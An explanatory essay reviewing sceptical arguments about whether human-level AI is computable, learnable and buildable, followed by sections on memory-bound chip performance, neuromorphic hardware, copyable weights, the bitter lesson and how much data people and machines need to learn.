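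In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they assert. A task might be uncomputable, or computable but only in an impossibly long time. A model might be unable to learn the task from a feasible amount of data, or unable to represent it at all. Or the task might not be a computational process. Penrose asserts the first and most sweeping limit, uncomputability, which no Turing machine (the idealised computer with unlimited memory that Alan Turing described in 1936) can overcome. He allows that thinking may be computation in some broader sense, as long as no Turing machine can do it.

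He therefore needed a physical process in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that quantum states in microtubules, the protein tubes inside neurons, collapse in a way that depends on gravity. The proposal depends on new physics that nobody has confirmed. Ordinary quantum mechanics wouldn't be enough, because a digital computer can calculate its predictions, though the time required may grow exponentially with the number of particles.

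It also requires quantum states to last long enough to affect thinking. Contact with surrounding molecules destroys them, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that this takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain, whereas the processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Even the longest-lived states would last only a ten-billionth as long as the fastest of these processes. Hameroff and colleagues recalculated the time as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least ten times too short, and suggested ways that cells might extend it.

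### Continuous signals and living cells

A neuron's voltage can take any value within its range, but a digital computer stores only a limited number of digits. If the brain used infinitely many digits, a computer could never match it exactly. Noise prevents the brain from using that many, because the random motion of molecules keeps changing the smaller digits.

Suppose a signal is 100 times as large as the noise and contains no frequency above 1,000 cycles a second. Sampling it 2,000 times a second captures all of it. Each sample can distinguish about 100 levels, which is 6.6 bits, so the signal carries about 13,000 bits a second. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number distinguishes about 17 million levels, so its rounding errors are far smaller than the noise.

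Small errors can still grow, so a simulated brain might soon choose a different word from the one the original would have chosen. But the original would also have chosen differently if its own noise had been slightly different. A useful machine only has to say something as good as what the original would have said.

Brooks, a roboticist, had a different worry about Turing's idea of computation. It deals with functions of whole numbers, whereas animals respond to changing stimuli over long periods, and their responses alter what they sense next. But a program that reads sensors and drives motors also responds to changing input and alters what it senses next. Brooks mainly argued that modelling brains on computers and computers on brains had led research in both fields into a dead end, and that they needed new models.

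Bray objected on chemical grounds. He thought it naive to represent a synapse with a single line of code, because a synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein that interact in complicated ways. He concluded that reproducing the brain would take other materials and different designs. But he also wrote that we should use copper and silicon for machines that are "ever more intelligent and dexterous", so on usefulness he is closer to supporting digital hardware than opposing it.

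One of Bray's inferences does threaten the computability premise. He wrote that nobody knows how to give a machine emotion, motivation or creativity, so something important must be missing from the microchip. But what is missing could just as well be software. A computer can also simulate a synapse with far more than one line of code. Simulating the cell's metabolism as well would take a great deal of computation, about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, but it would still be computable.

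### Skill without rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't consist of following rules. A driver who brakes for a child near the kerb doesn't look up a rule about children and kerbs. If she did, she would need a second rule to tell her when the first applied, a third for the second, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because they already have a sense of what matters in a situation.

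Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, in which programmers tried to write down what experts know. His objection is much weaker against learned networks. The designers of ResNet-152, an image classifier, gave it a procedure for adjusting weights and many labelled pictures, but no rules for recognising a dog. The computer follows rules for multiplying and adding, but those aren't rules about dogs, and a skill that no one can put into words may still be learnable. Dreyfus later accepted that his argument about rules didn't apply to neural networks, but he still doubted that, without human needs and a human body, they would generalise as people do.

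### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that nobody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system with a human's range of abilities. They say that the brain is a complex system and that the only way to engineer its intelligence is to emulate it in software. That requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. They argue that no such model is possible for a complex system, partly because averaging the system's behaviour over space and time loses information, and partly because its next step depends on more of its history than the last step or two. In their view, an approximate model also fails because its errors grow exponentially.

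The computer scientist William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), points out that "cannot" in this argument may mean either that no known mathematics can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, stronger claim but mostly support the first. For example, they write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any "known type" of model. To rule out future discoveries, they appeal to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

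Turing gave a real proof of impossibility when he showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, which is a contradiction. Rapaport finds no proof like this in the book.

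He also questions whether a machine needs such a precise model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. A balloonist can fly without tracking every atom of gas. Landgrebe and Smith themselves count steam engines and computers as complex systems, and people build both. A machine that acts in the world can also correct its mistakes. A driver who drifts left sees it and steers back, so her errors don't grow the way they would in a forecast made an hour earlier.

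AI has advanced without the kind of theory that Landgrebe and Smith demand. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind attributes its progress to repeated trial and improvement rather than prior scientific understanding. Landgrebe and Smith also held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport notes that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, though he agrees with them that it doesn't understand what it writes.

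His review doesn't prove that AGI is possible. Every model leaves something out, and he grants that it matters how much a machine can leave out and still work in the real world. Different jobs will tolerate different amounts of error, so this limit is something to measure.

### The intractability proof

Van Rooij and colleagues offer a theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to produce humanlike AI by machine learning. They make the job as easy as they can by assuming that the data contain no errors, that a suitable program exists, and that Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

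In the formal version, a situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits, and a behaviour is a string of *m* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set that people might display in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia can draw examples of situations and behaviours from a distribution *D*. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a limit *K*, that satisfies:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

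The left side is the probability that the program behaves like a human in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. The learning method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

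This is a very low standard. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are humanlike in every situation, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. For situations 100 digits long and a margin of 1/*n*², the program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time.

The theorem is that no method can do this efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Inefficient methods soon become impractical as *n* grows. On a computer that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about a second for *n* = 50 but about 40 million years for *n* = 100.

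The proof is a reduction: it shows that an efficient method for Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve another problem that is known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples (*x*, *y*), where *x* has *n* digits and *y* is a single digit, and a limit *k* on the length of programs. It also comes with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program within the limit predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program within the limit does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which. The reduction goes like this:

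1. Suppose that a method *M* solves Dr Ingenia's problem efficiently.
2. Give *M* the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with *x* as the situation, *y* as the behaviour and *K* = *k*.
3. Test the program that *M* returns on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each run of *M* has a reasonable probability of finding a better-than-chance program, so repeated runs are very likely to find one. If only one run in a hundred succeeds on average, the probability that 500 runs all fail is under 1%. If no better-than-chance program exists, *M* can't find one. So *M* would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, so *M* can't exist. Like most results of this kind, the conclusion depends on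 a standard but unproven assumption, roughly that some problems whose answers are quick to check can't be solved efficiently.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and say the same of models of language, reasoning or perception alone. They argue that if a system seems humanlike, its users haven't tested it severely enough.

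### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the distribution *D*. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr Ingenia's problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it comes from Perfect-vs-Chance and can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof shows that no single method efficiently learns every such distribution, and theorists had known much the same since the 1980s. It doesn't rule out a method that learns human behaviour well but fails on many of the other distributions.

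Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have learned to do it. The proof would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

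The underlying mistake is to assume that if a general problem is hard, a particular case of it must be hard too. Satisfiability, for example, asks whether a logical formula can be true for some choice of its variables. No one knows an efficient method for all formulas, but there is one for formulas whose clauses each have only two terms. Showing that a particular formula is hard therefore requires an argument about that formula, just as showing that human behaviour is hard to learn requires an argument about human behaviour.

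The data a computer would need to learn from to do a brain's work appears to have a great deal of structure. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs have regular patterns at every scale. Learning methods can exploit such structure through inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn images well partly because they check for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture. The standard examples of unlearnable data, by contrast, come from cryptographic hash functions and similar functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output.

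A person can compute a hash function by hand, so someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy replies that people do such calculations with pen and paper. The task may become much easier to learn if the training data include the written steps, and artificial if they don't, like predicting encrypted messages without ever seeing the key. For useful work, a machine can compute a hash function by running the standard code.

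Van Rooij and colleagues say their idealised version sets a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, because Dr Ingenia has a much easier task than real engineers. That would be true if the idealisation only made the problem easier, but allowing any distribution may make it much harder. Guerzhoy's objection therefore succeeds against the headline claim. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof, published his objection in 2026. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and human behaviour might still be intractable to learn for some reason that nobody has found.

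The theorem also covers only one route to a useful machine. Dr Ingenia gets only examples of what people do. An engineer who also had a map of the brain's connections, or a simulator in which a program could practise, would be solving a different problem. And a useful machine doesn't need to make the same choices as a person. A calculator makes fewer arithmetic mistakes than a schoolchild, which makes it less humanlike but more useful.

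### Simulating and understanding

In 1980 Searle imagined himself in a room with English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the instructions, he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same instructions as a program does nothing he doesn't do. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

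Critics have replied that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Who is right hardly matters for usefulness, because the thought experiment assumes that the people outside get good answers. Rapaport adds that when a task consists of handling information, imitating it can amount to doing it. A simulated calculator really does give you the sum, even though a simulated storm gets nothing wet.

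A machine's lack of understanding would make it less useful if it led to worse answers, perhaps in unusual cases. But a thorough enough test could detect that difference in behaviour. The more serious exception is work in which people want someone to understand them. A widow who joins a bereavement group may want to talk to people who have felt what she feels. A machine that says the same words without feeling anything doesn't give her that. For this kind of help the behavioural premise may be false, and no test of task performance would reveal it.

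### From possible to buildable

Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Some programs would work in principle, but nobody could ever use them. One is a table that lists a good reply to every possible hour of typed conversation. At ten bits a second, an hour's typing comes to 36,000 bits, so the table would need 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ rows, or about 10¹⁰⁸³⁷. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

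If simulating every molecule in a brain takes 10⁴³ FLOP/s, it would require 10²² data centres like Colossus 2, which together would use as much power as about 25,000 suns. If a less detailed program is enough and needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a single accelerator can run it. The computability premise is equally true in both cases, but whether anyone can build the machine depends on how much detail the program can leave out and how far chips can still improve.

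Someone also has to find the program, and the three premises don't address whether anyone can. Guerzhoy observes that a surprising number of sceptical arguments about language models are claims about what the models can learn from a feasible amount of data, even though some sound like claims about what machines could ever do. Carlsmith called this issue findability.

Evolution produced human brains. Guerzhoy argues that if producing language users by a physical process is intractable, then either the standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. There is a third possibility, because intractability concerns how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and evolution solved one problem of a fixed size, with a whole planet and billions of years to do it. Colossus 2 would need about 3 trillion years to perform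 the 10⁴¹ FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor, so engineers need a method that takes far less computation. Guerzhoy expects any demonstration of a human-level language system to come before a proof that one is possible.

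## Whether the brain's architecture matters

A program that could do a brain's work would still need a machine that runs it at a useful speed. The speed depends on the machine's architecture, or how its parts fit together, as well as its throughput. A brain and a chip differ most in where they store learned information.

### Synapses and memory chips

A synapse stores the strength of a connection and applies it whenever a spike arrives, so the brain never has to fetch that strength from somewhere else.

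An ordinary chip follows a design, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, that keeps memory and processors apart so that one machine can run any program. To use one of a neural network's weights, the chip first copies it from memory into a small store beside the arithmetic units. The store can't hold a large network, so the chip soon overwrites that weight with another and has to fetch it again the next time.

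The brain also leaves most of its synapses idle at any moment, whereas a conventional language model uses nearly every weight for every word it generates. Some newer models use fewer. Mixtral 8×7B divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few at a time, so 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights are active for any one word. But all the experts have to stay in memory, as Patel and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

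Regions of the brain specialise. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, holds about four-fifths of the neurons, and the hippocampus helps form new memories. Chemical signals that reach many synapses at once regulate learning. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when a monkey received juice it didn't expect. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead, and if no juice followed, they fired less than usual when it was due. Dopamine thus signals whether things went better or worse than expected, and it influences how recently active synapses change. Gradient descent instead calculates a separate correction for every weight from the error in the network's output.

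Digital computers can be massively parallel at the level of circuits, which is the level most comparable to networks of neurons, as the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini notes in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025). The popular contrast between parallel brains and serial computers is therefore misleading, and Piccinini rejects it as a reason for denying that brains are digital computers. He thinks neural signals aren't digital for other reasons. He also stresses that an algorithm can run only on an architecture that suits it, so a method that works well in a brain may work badly on a chip.

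### Why a fast chip writes slowly

Fetching a number takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, by John Hennessy of Stanford (2026), lists 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two 16-bit numbers and 1,300 to 2,600 for one access to memory outside the chip. Each access brings in 64 bits, or four 16-bit weights, so fetching a weight takes 300 to 600 times as much energy as multiplying by it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside AI processors, uses about a quarter of the energy per access, so fetching a weight still takes roughly 100 times as much energy as multiplying by it. The energy figures come from older chips, but Patel and Singh find that the gap hasn't closed as transistors have improved.

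Fetching also takes time. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. One example is LLaMA-3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, running on Google's TPU v7. The chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, reads 7,370 gigabytes a second and performs 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits.

1. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on one chip.
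2. To write one token for one user, the chip reads every weight once: 140 ÷ 7,370 = 0.019 seconds.
3. It does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At full speed that takes 0.00006 seconds.
4. Reading therefore takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. The chip can write at most 53 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are busy 0.3% of the time.

A chip with ten times the FLOP/s would still generate 53 tokens a second, but one with twice the memory bandwidth would generate about 105.

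Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. Keeping the arithmetic units busy would take about 300 users. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for each user's text, called the key-value cache, and reread them for every token. Patel and Singh calculate that this model's cache takes 1.3 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000. The 52 gigabytes left on the chip can hold the caches of about 38 users with the shorter text or one user with the longer. Even with 38 users, the arithmetic units would be busy less than a tenth of the time.

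Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the time needed to read the weights to a quarter, usually with little loss of accuracy. When training or processing a prompt, however, the chip can process many tokens at once and reuse each weight, so FLOP/s usually limits the speed.

Chips often fail to reach even the speed their memory allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed a model of about 7 billion weights generating text for a single user. On an Nvidia H100, reading the weights should have taken 3.93 milliseconds per token, but each token took 14.83 milliseconds. The L4, a much slower and cheaper chip, came within about 20% of its memory limit.

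Chen attributes the gap to the delay each time the main processor starts another small calculation on the H100. When he recorded the whole sequence of calculations and replayed it, the time fell to 11.78 milliseconds. That removed only a little over a quarter of the gap, so most of it probably has other causes.

### Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, used the memory problem to argue against expecting AGI. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) says that people who expect AGI treat computation as an abstract idea when it is physical.

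1. Useful computation has to bring distant information together and then combine it. Smaller transistors make the combining cheaper, but the cost of moving data rises with the square of the distance.
2. Steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. For years, better graphics processors (GPUs) supplied them at roughly constant cost.
3. GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as HBM and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic.
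4. Better ways of connecting chips in racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027. Scaling up models will become unaffordable within a year or two.
5. The transformer is already close to the best architecture physics allows, so cleverer design won't make up the difference.

He also requires AGI to do physical work, and expects the cost of collecting real-world data to prevent that.

Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the cloud company Together AI, replied the same month. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu says that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' FLOP/s, and that running models often uses less than 10%. He thinks designing software and hardware together can recover much of the unused capacity. He also says that existing models were trained on old hardware, so they don't show what the newest clusters of more than 100,000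 GPUs can do.

Much of the idle computing capacity Fu hopes to use is capacity that Dettmers calls useless. Dettmers says a company could easily build a chip with 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but that memory couldn't supply it with data fast enough. In the TPU example, serving one user leaves 99.7% of the throughput unused, and tidier programming wouldn't change that while the model reads every weight for every token. The software has to do more computation with each weight it fetches. Speculative decoding does this by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all in a single pass. If three guesses in a row are right, the large model has read its weights once instead of three times. *A3C3* (2026), on the joint design of algorithms and chips, similarly calls for rethinking how models generate text.

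Chen's tests support Fu's view of how much software matters. On the same L4 chip, a standard 16-bit model took 62.32 milliseconds per token, while a 4-bit version took 45.24 with one program and 17.36 with another. But such gains are limited too. Going from 20% to full use of the hardware in training would give a factor of five, which is about how much the computation used to train the largest models has been growing every year.

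The chips of 2026 don't support the claim that GPUs have stopped improving. A table in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) implies that a Rubin processor can have about four times the memory bandwidth of an H100, which came out in 2022. Dettmers has a stronger argument on cost. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, and that prices for all kinds of memory surged in 2026. Arithmetic speed also continues to grow faster than memory bandwidth. From TPU v5p to TPU v7, FLOP/s rose fivefold and bandwidth 2.7-fold. Hennessy concludes that the easy gains from specialised chips are "largely harvested", which is close to Dettmers's view.

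Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini models might mark a plateau. Models kept improving through September 2026, which counts against an immediate plateau, but his limit of one or two years hasn't passed yet. The improvement doesn't show that Fu is right either, since it could have come from larger budgets rather than more efficient use of chips.

AGI could still arrive even if Dettmers is right about GPUs. The hardware that companies already own may be enough, as it is on Carlsmith's best guess, and progress can continue even if it is expensive. Dettmers also doesn't prove that the transformer is nearly optimal. The brain is evidence that physics allows a far more energy-efficient design, since it runs on 20 watts and doesn't move its weights back and forth between memory and processor.

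The two men disagree less about usefulness. When they debated in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they came to agree on the value of putting AI to use, according to the episode's notes. That month Dettmers wrote that agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, should write more than 90% of code and text. He also said that an AI model had produced over 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, mostly from his dictation.

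### Chips built more like brains

Designers can shorten the distance data travels from memory without copying neurons. The AI chip companies Cerebras and Groq put all the memory on the processor chip, but language models became too large for it and both companies had to add external memory. Another approach, which comes closest to the synapse's arrangement, puts small processors inside the memory chips. Ma and Patterson say this gives five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. However, software must divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate, so a 140-gigabyte model would become at least 2,000 pieces.

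For data centres, Ma and Patterson prefer a compromise that puts processors on separate chips very close to the memory. This improves bandwidth per watt by only two to five times, but the pieces a model is split into can be a thousand times larger. The more brainlike layout suits today's models less well because their parts must constantly exchange results. It may work better on phones, which run smaller models for one user at a time.

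Neuromorphic chips go further and imitate neurons. Intel's Loihi 2 keeps memory beside many small processing cores, which work mostly when a signal arrives. Hala Point, a system Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines these chips to provide 1.15 billion artificial neurons, about 1% of the number in a human brain. According to Sandia National Labs' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, it is ten times faster than its 50-million-neuron predecessor.

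Intel claims that Hala Point performs up to 15 trillion operations per second per watt on networks with few connections, without collecting inputs into batches. Nvidia's specification for a Rubin accelerator implies about 25 trillion, though for arithmetic on less precise numbers. Both figures are manufacturers' best cases, and neither measures the energy used in a real task.

*Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) tested Loihi 2 against an Nvidia Jetson, a small GPU for robots and other devices, on recognising spoken digits, and reports low energy use and fast responses on Loihi 2. But the network was so small that the Jetson spent most of its time starting calculations. When the Jetson processed many recordings together instead of one at a time, its energy use per recording fell by up to a factor of 20, although each answer took longer. Testing one recording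 at a time is fair for a device that has to respond to a voice immediately, but not for a data centre sorting a million stored recordings.

The most relevant test used a language model with 370 million weights. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), researchers replaced the transformer's large matrix multiplications with simpler operations and spread the model's 24 blocks over 24 chips. A version with less precise weights lost no accuracy when tested on a GPU. *Neuromorphic Principles* reports that the model ran up to three times as fast as transformer models on a small GPU and used half the energy.

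Those figures are estimates from a preliminary implementation. The comparison changed both the network and the chip, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. LLaMA-3 70B has about 190 times as many weights. At the same number of weights per chip, it would need about 4,500 chips, roughly four times as many as Hala Point has.

No neuromorphic system has yet matched conventional hardware on large models. Patel and Singh call the approach promising but not ready for production at that scale, and Intel described continuously learning neuromorphic language models as something for the future. The strongest case for using these chips is in small devices that have to react immediately on little power.

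### Mortal computers and copies

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that the brain saves energy by giving up the ability to copy what it has learned onto other hardware. He points out that digital computing uses a lot of energy to make every machine carry out the same instructions in exactly the same way. As a result, if one computer breaks, another can load the same weights.

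A cheaper, analogue machine could do arithmetic with voltages and currents. If an input is a voltage and a weight is a conductance (how easily current flows through a component), the current is their product, and currents that meet on a wire add together. No two analogue machines would be exactly alike, so each would have to learn weights that suited its own hardware. Those weights would be of little use in any other machine, and what a machine had learned would be lost when it failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation. Brains are mortal in this sense, because one person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another person's brain.

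A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only by showing its answers to a student, which adjusts its own weights until it gives similar ones. Digital models can share their weights directly. A thousand copies can each learn from different data and average their changes, so that every copy benefits from all the data. Moravec had pointed out in 1998 that trained programs can be copied, and Hinton added that the copies can pool what they learn.

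The 70 billion weights of LLaMA-3, at 16 bits each, take up 1.1 × 10¹² bits. A data-centre link that carries 400 billion bits a second can send them in about three seconds. A person communicating at ten bits a second would need about 3,500 years. This overstates the difference because many of those bits are redundant, but even at 4 bits per weight, a person would need almost 900 years.

By 2023 these considerations had led Hinton to suspect that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence, although it uses far more energy. The ability to copy a model is clearly useful, since a firm that has trained one good model can run a million copies. But the copies share the same blind spots, so asking a second copy to check the first is less reassuring than asking a second person. The copies also pool experience only if someone trains them together, which doesn't happen automatically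 when people use them.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), gave the best-known argument against building human designs into AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have worked best. Sutton says researchers repeatedly tried to build their ideas of how people think into their systems. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but later held back progress, and methods based on search and learning overtook it as computers got faster. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made.

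Go provides strong evidence. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 100 games to none. But most human work lacks Go's exact rules and a simulator that can run millions of trials.

Vision gives more mixed results. Convolutional networks owe part of their design to research on the visual cortex, where many cells respond to simple patterns in small patches of the scene. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared them with transformers, which had far fewer built-in assumptions about images. After training on about a million pictures, the transformers did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on 300 million, they did as well or better. So enough data can replace the brain-inspired structure, but the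 structure may still help when data is scarce, as when a designer has only a few thousand X-rays of a rare disease.

The lesson also doesn't show that structure is unimportant. The transformer, a particular network structure, accounts for most of the measured gain in training efficiency at large scale. It succeeded partly because it lets a chip process all the words of a training text at once, which the older LSTM couldn't do. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that ideas often succeed because they suit the machines available. Hennessy calls today's networks a "crude model for neurons (but good for silicon)". Brainlike networks may therefore have fared worse partly because researchers had to test them on chips designed for something else.

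Computing has also influenced neuroscience. Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the difference between successive predictions of reward. In 1997, Schultz and two theorists, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, used this method to explain the dopamine recordings. The brain seems to use something like it, so an idea can be brainlike and also be the kind of general method Sutton favors.

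Sutton's argument depends on computation continuing to get much cheaper, and Dettmers says that trend has stopped. If Dettmers is right, researchers can't rely on bigger machines to make up for inefficient designs, so they have more reason to copy the brain's sparse activity and local memory. Mixture-of-experts models already use a form of sparse activity on conventional chips, without imitating neurons.

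## Learning from little data

The image-recognition transformers that Dosovitskiy's team tested needed about 300 million pictures to catch up with networks with more built-in structure. A child who has seen one giraffe in a picture book can usually recognise the next. The child has better sample efficiency, meaning she needs less data or practice to reach a given level of skill.

The criticism that AI needs too much data to learn took its present form in 2017, when Brenden Lake and colleagues published *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. One of their examples was DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. DQN practised each game for about 924 hours of playing time, while the professional player DeepMind compared it with had practised for about two. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, DQN still scored less than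 a tenth as much as the person. Lake's team argued that people use their existing ideas about objects, causes and goals to build a model of how a new game works, whereas the networks of the time mostly matched patterns.

### What a fair comparison states

Comparing two learners requires choosing a skill and a standard, counting the examples, hours or actions each learner takes to reach that standard, and stating what each knew beforehand. DQN began with random weights, while the professional player already had a lifetime of experience with objects that fall, sink and block the way.

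In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge helps people learn a new game. They changed the appearance of objects such as keys, monsters and ladders in a simple platform game so that players couldn't recognize them. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but took over 20 minutes when the main visual clues were hidden, and they explored almost at random. Most of the changes made little difference to a learning program, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects.

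Comparisons of how much experience people and machines need to learn to drive depend heavily on whether they count what people learned beforehand. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles on public roads, over 300,000 times as far, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. But the teenager has also spent about 93,000 waking hours looking at things and moving around them. If those hours count, Waymo's cars have had only about 70 times as much experience as the teenager. Both ratios are rough, because companies don't train on every mile their cars drive and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

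The essay concludes that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons like the first one. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objected in the comments that some of the gap would remain in a fair comparison. He said nobody has a general learning program that could spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading and playing games, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essayist replied that there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method, which nobody has tried, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving.

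Programs have since closed much of the gap in Atari games that Lake's team described. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to predict the results of its moves. After about two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 games was 1.29 times the human baseline, though it had started with no knowledge of objects or ladders. People still did better in 11 of the games, including Frostbite, where rewards come only after a long run of correct moves, so a learner that explores blindly rarely finds out what to do.

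### Words, bytes and tokens

Language exposure is usually measured in words. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, assumes that a child has heard 100 million words (10⁸) by the age of 13. That may be too high, because recordings of children under four suggest that they hear only a few million words from adults each year. The leading open models train on 1.5 to 4 × 10¹³ tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 2 × 10¹³ tokens is 1.5 × 10¹³ words, or 150,000 times the BabyLM figure for a 13-year-old.

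Dwarkesh puts the gap between the amount of language a person encounters by adulthood and the amount a model is trained on at "close to a million fold". He assumes that a person encounters 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood, and that a model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. On those figures, the ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

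Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects that children learn mostly by looking. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and at one byte a second each they carry 2 megabytes a second, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes in four years. A language model trained on twenty trillion tokens of text, at three bytes each, has taken in 6 × 10¹³ bytes, about half as much.

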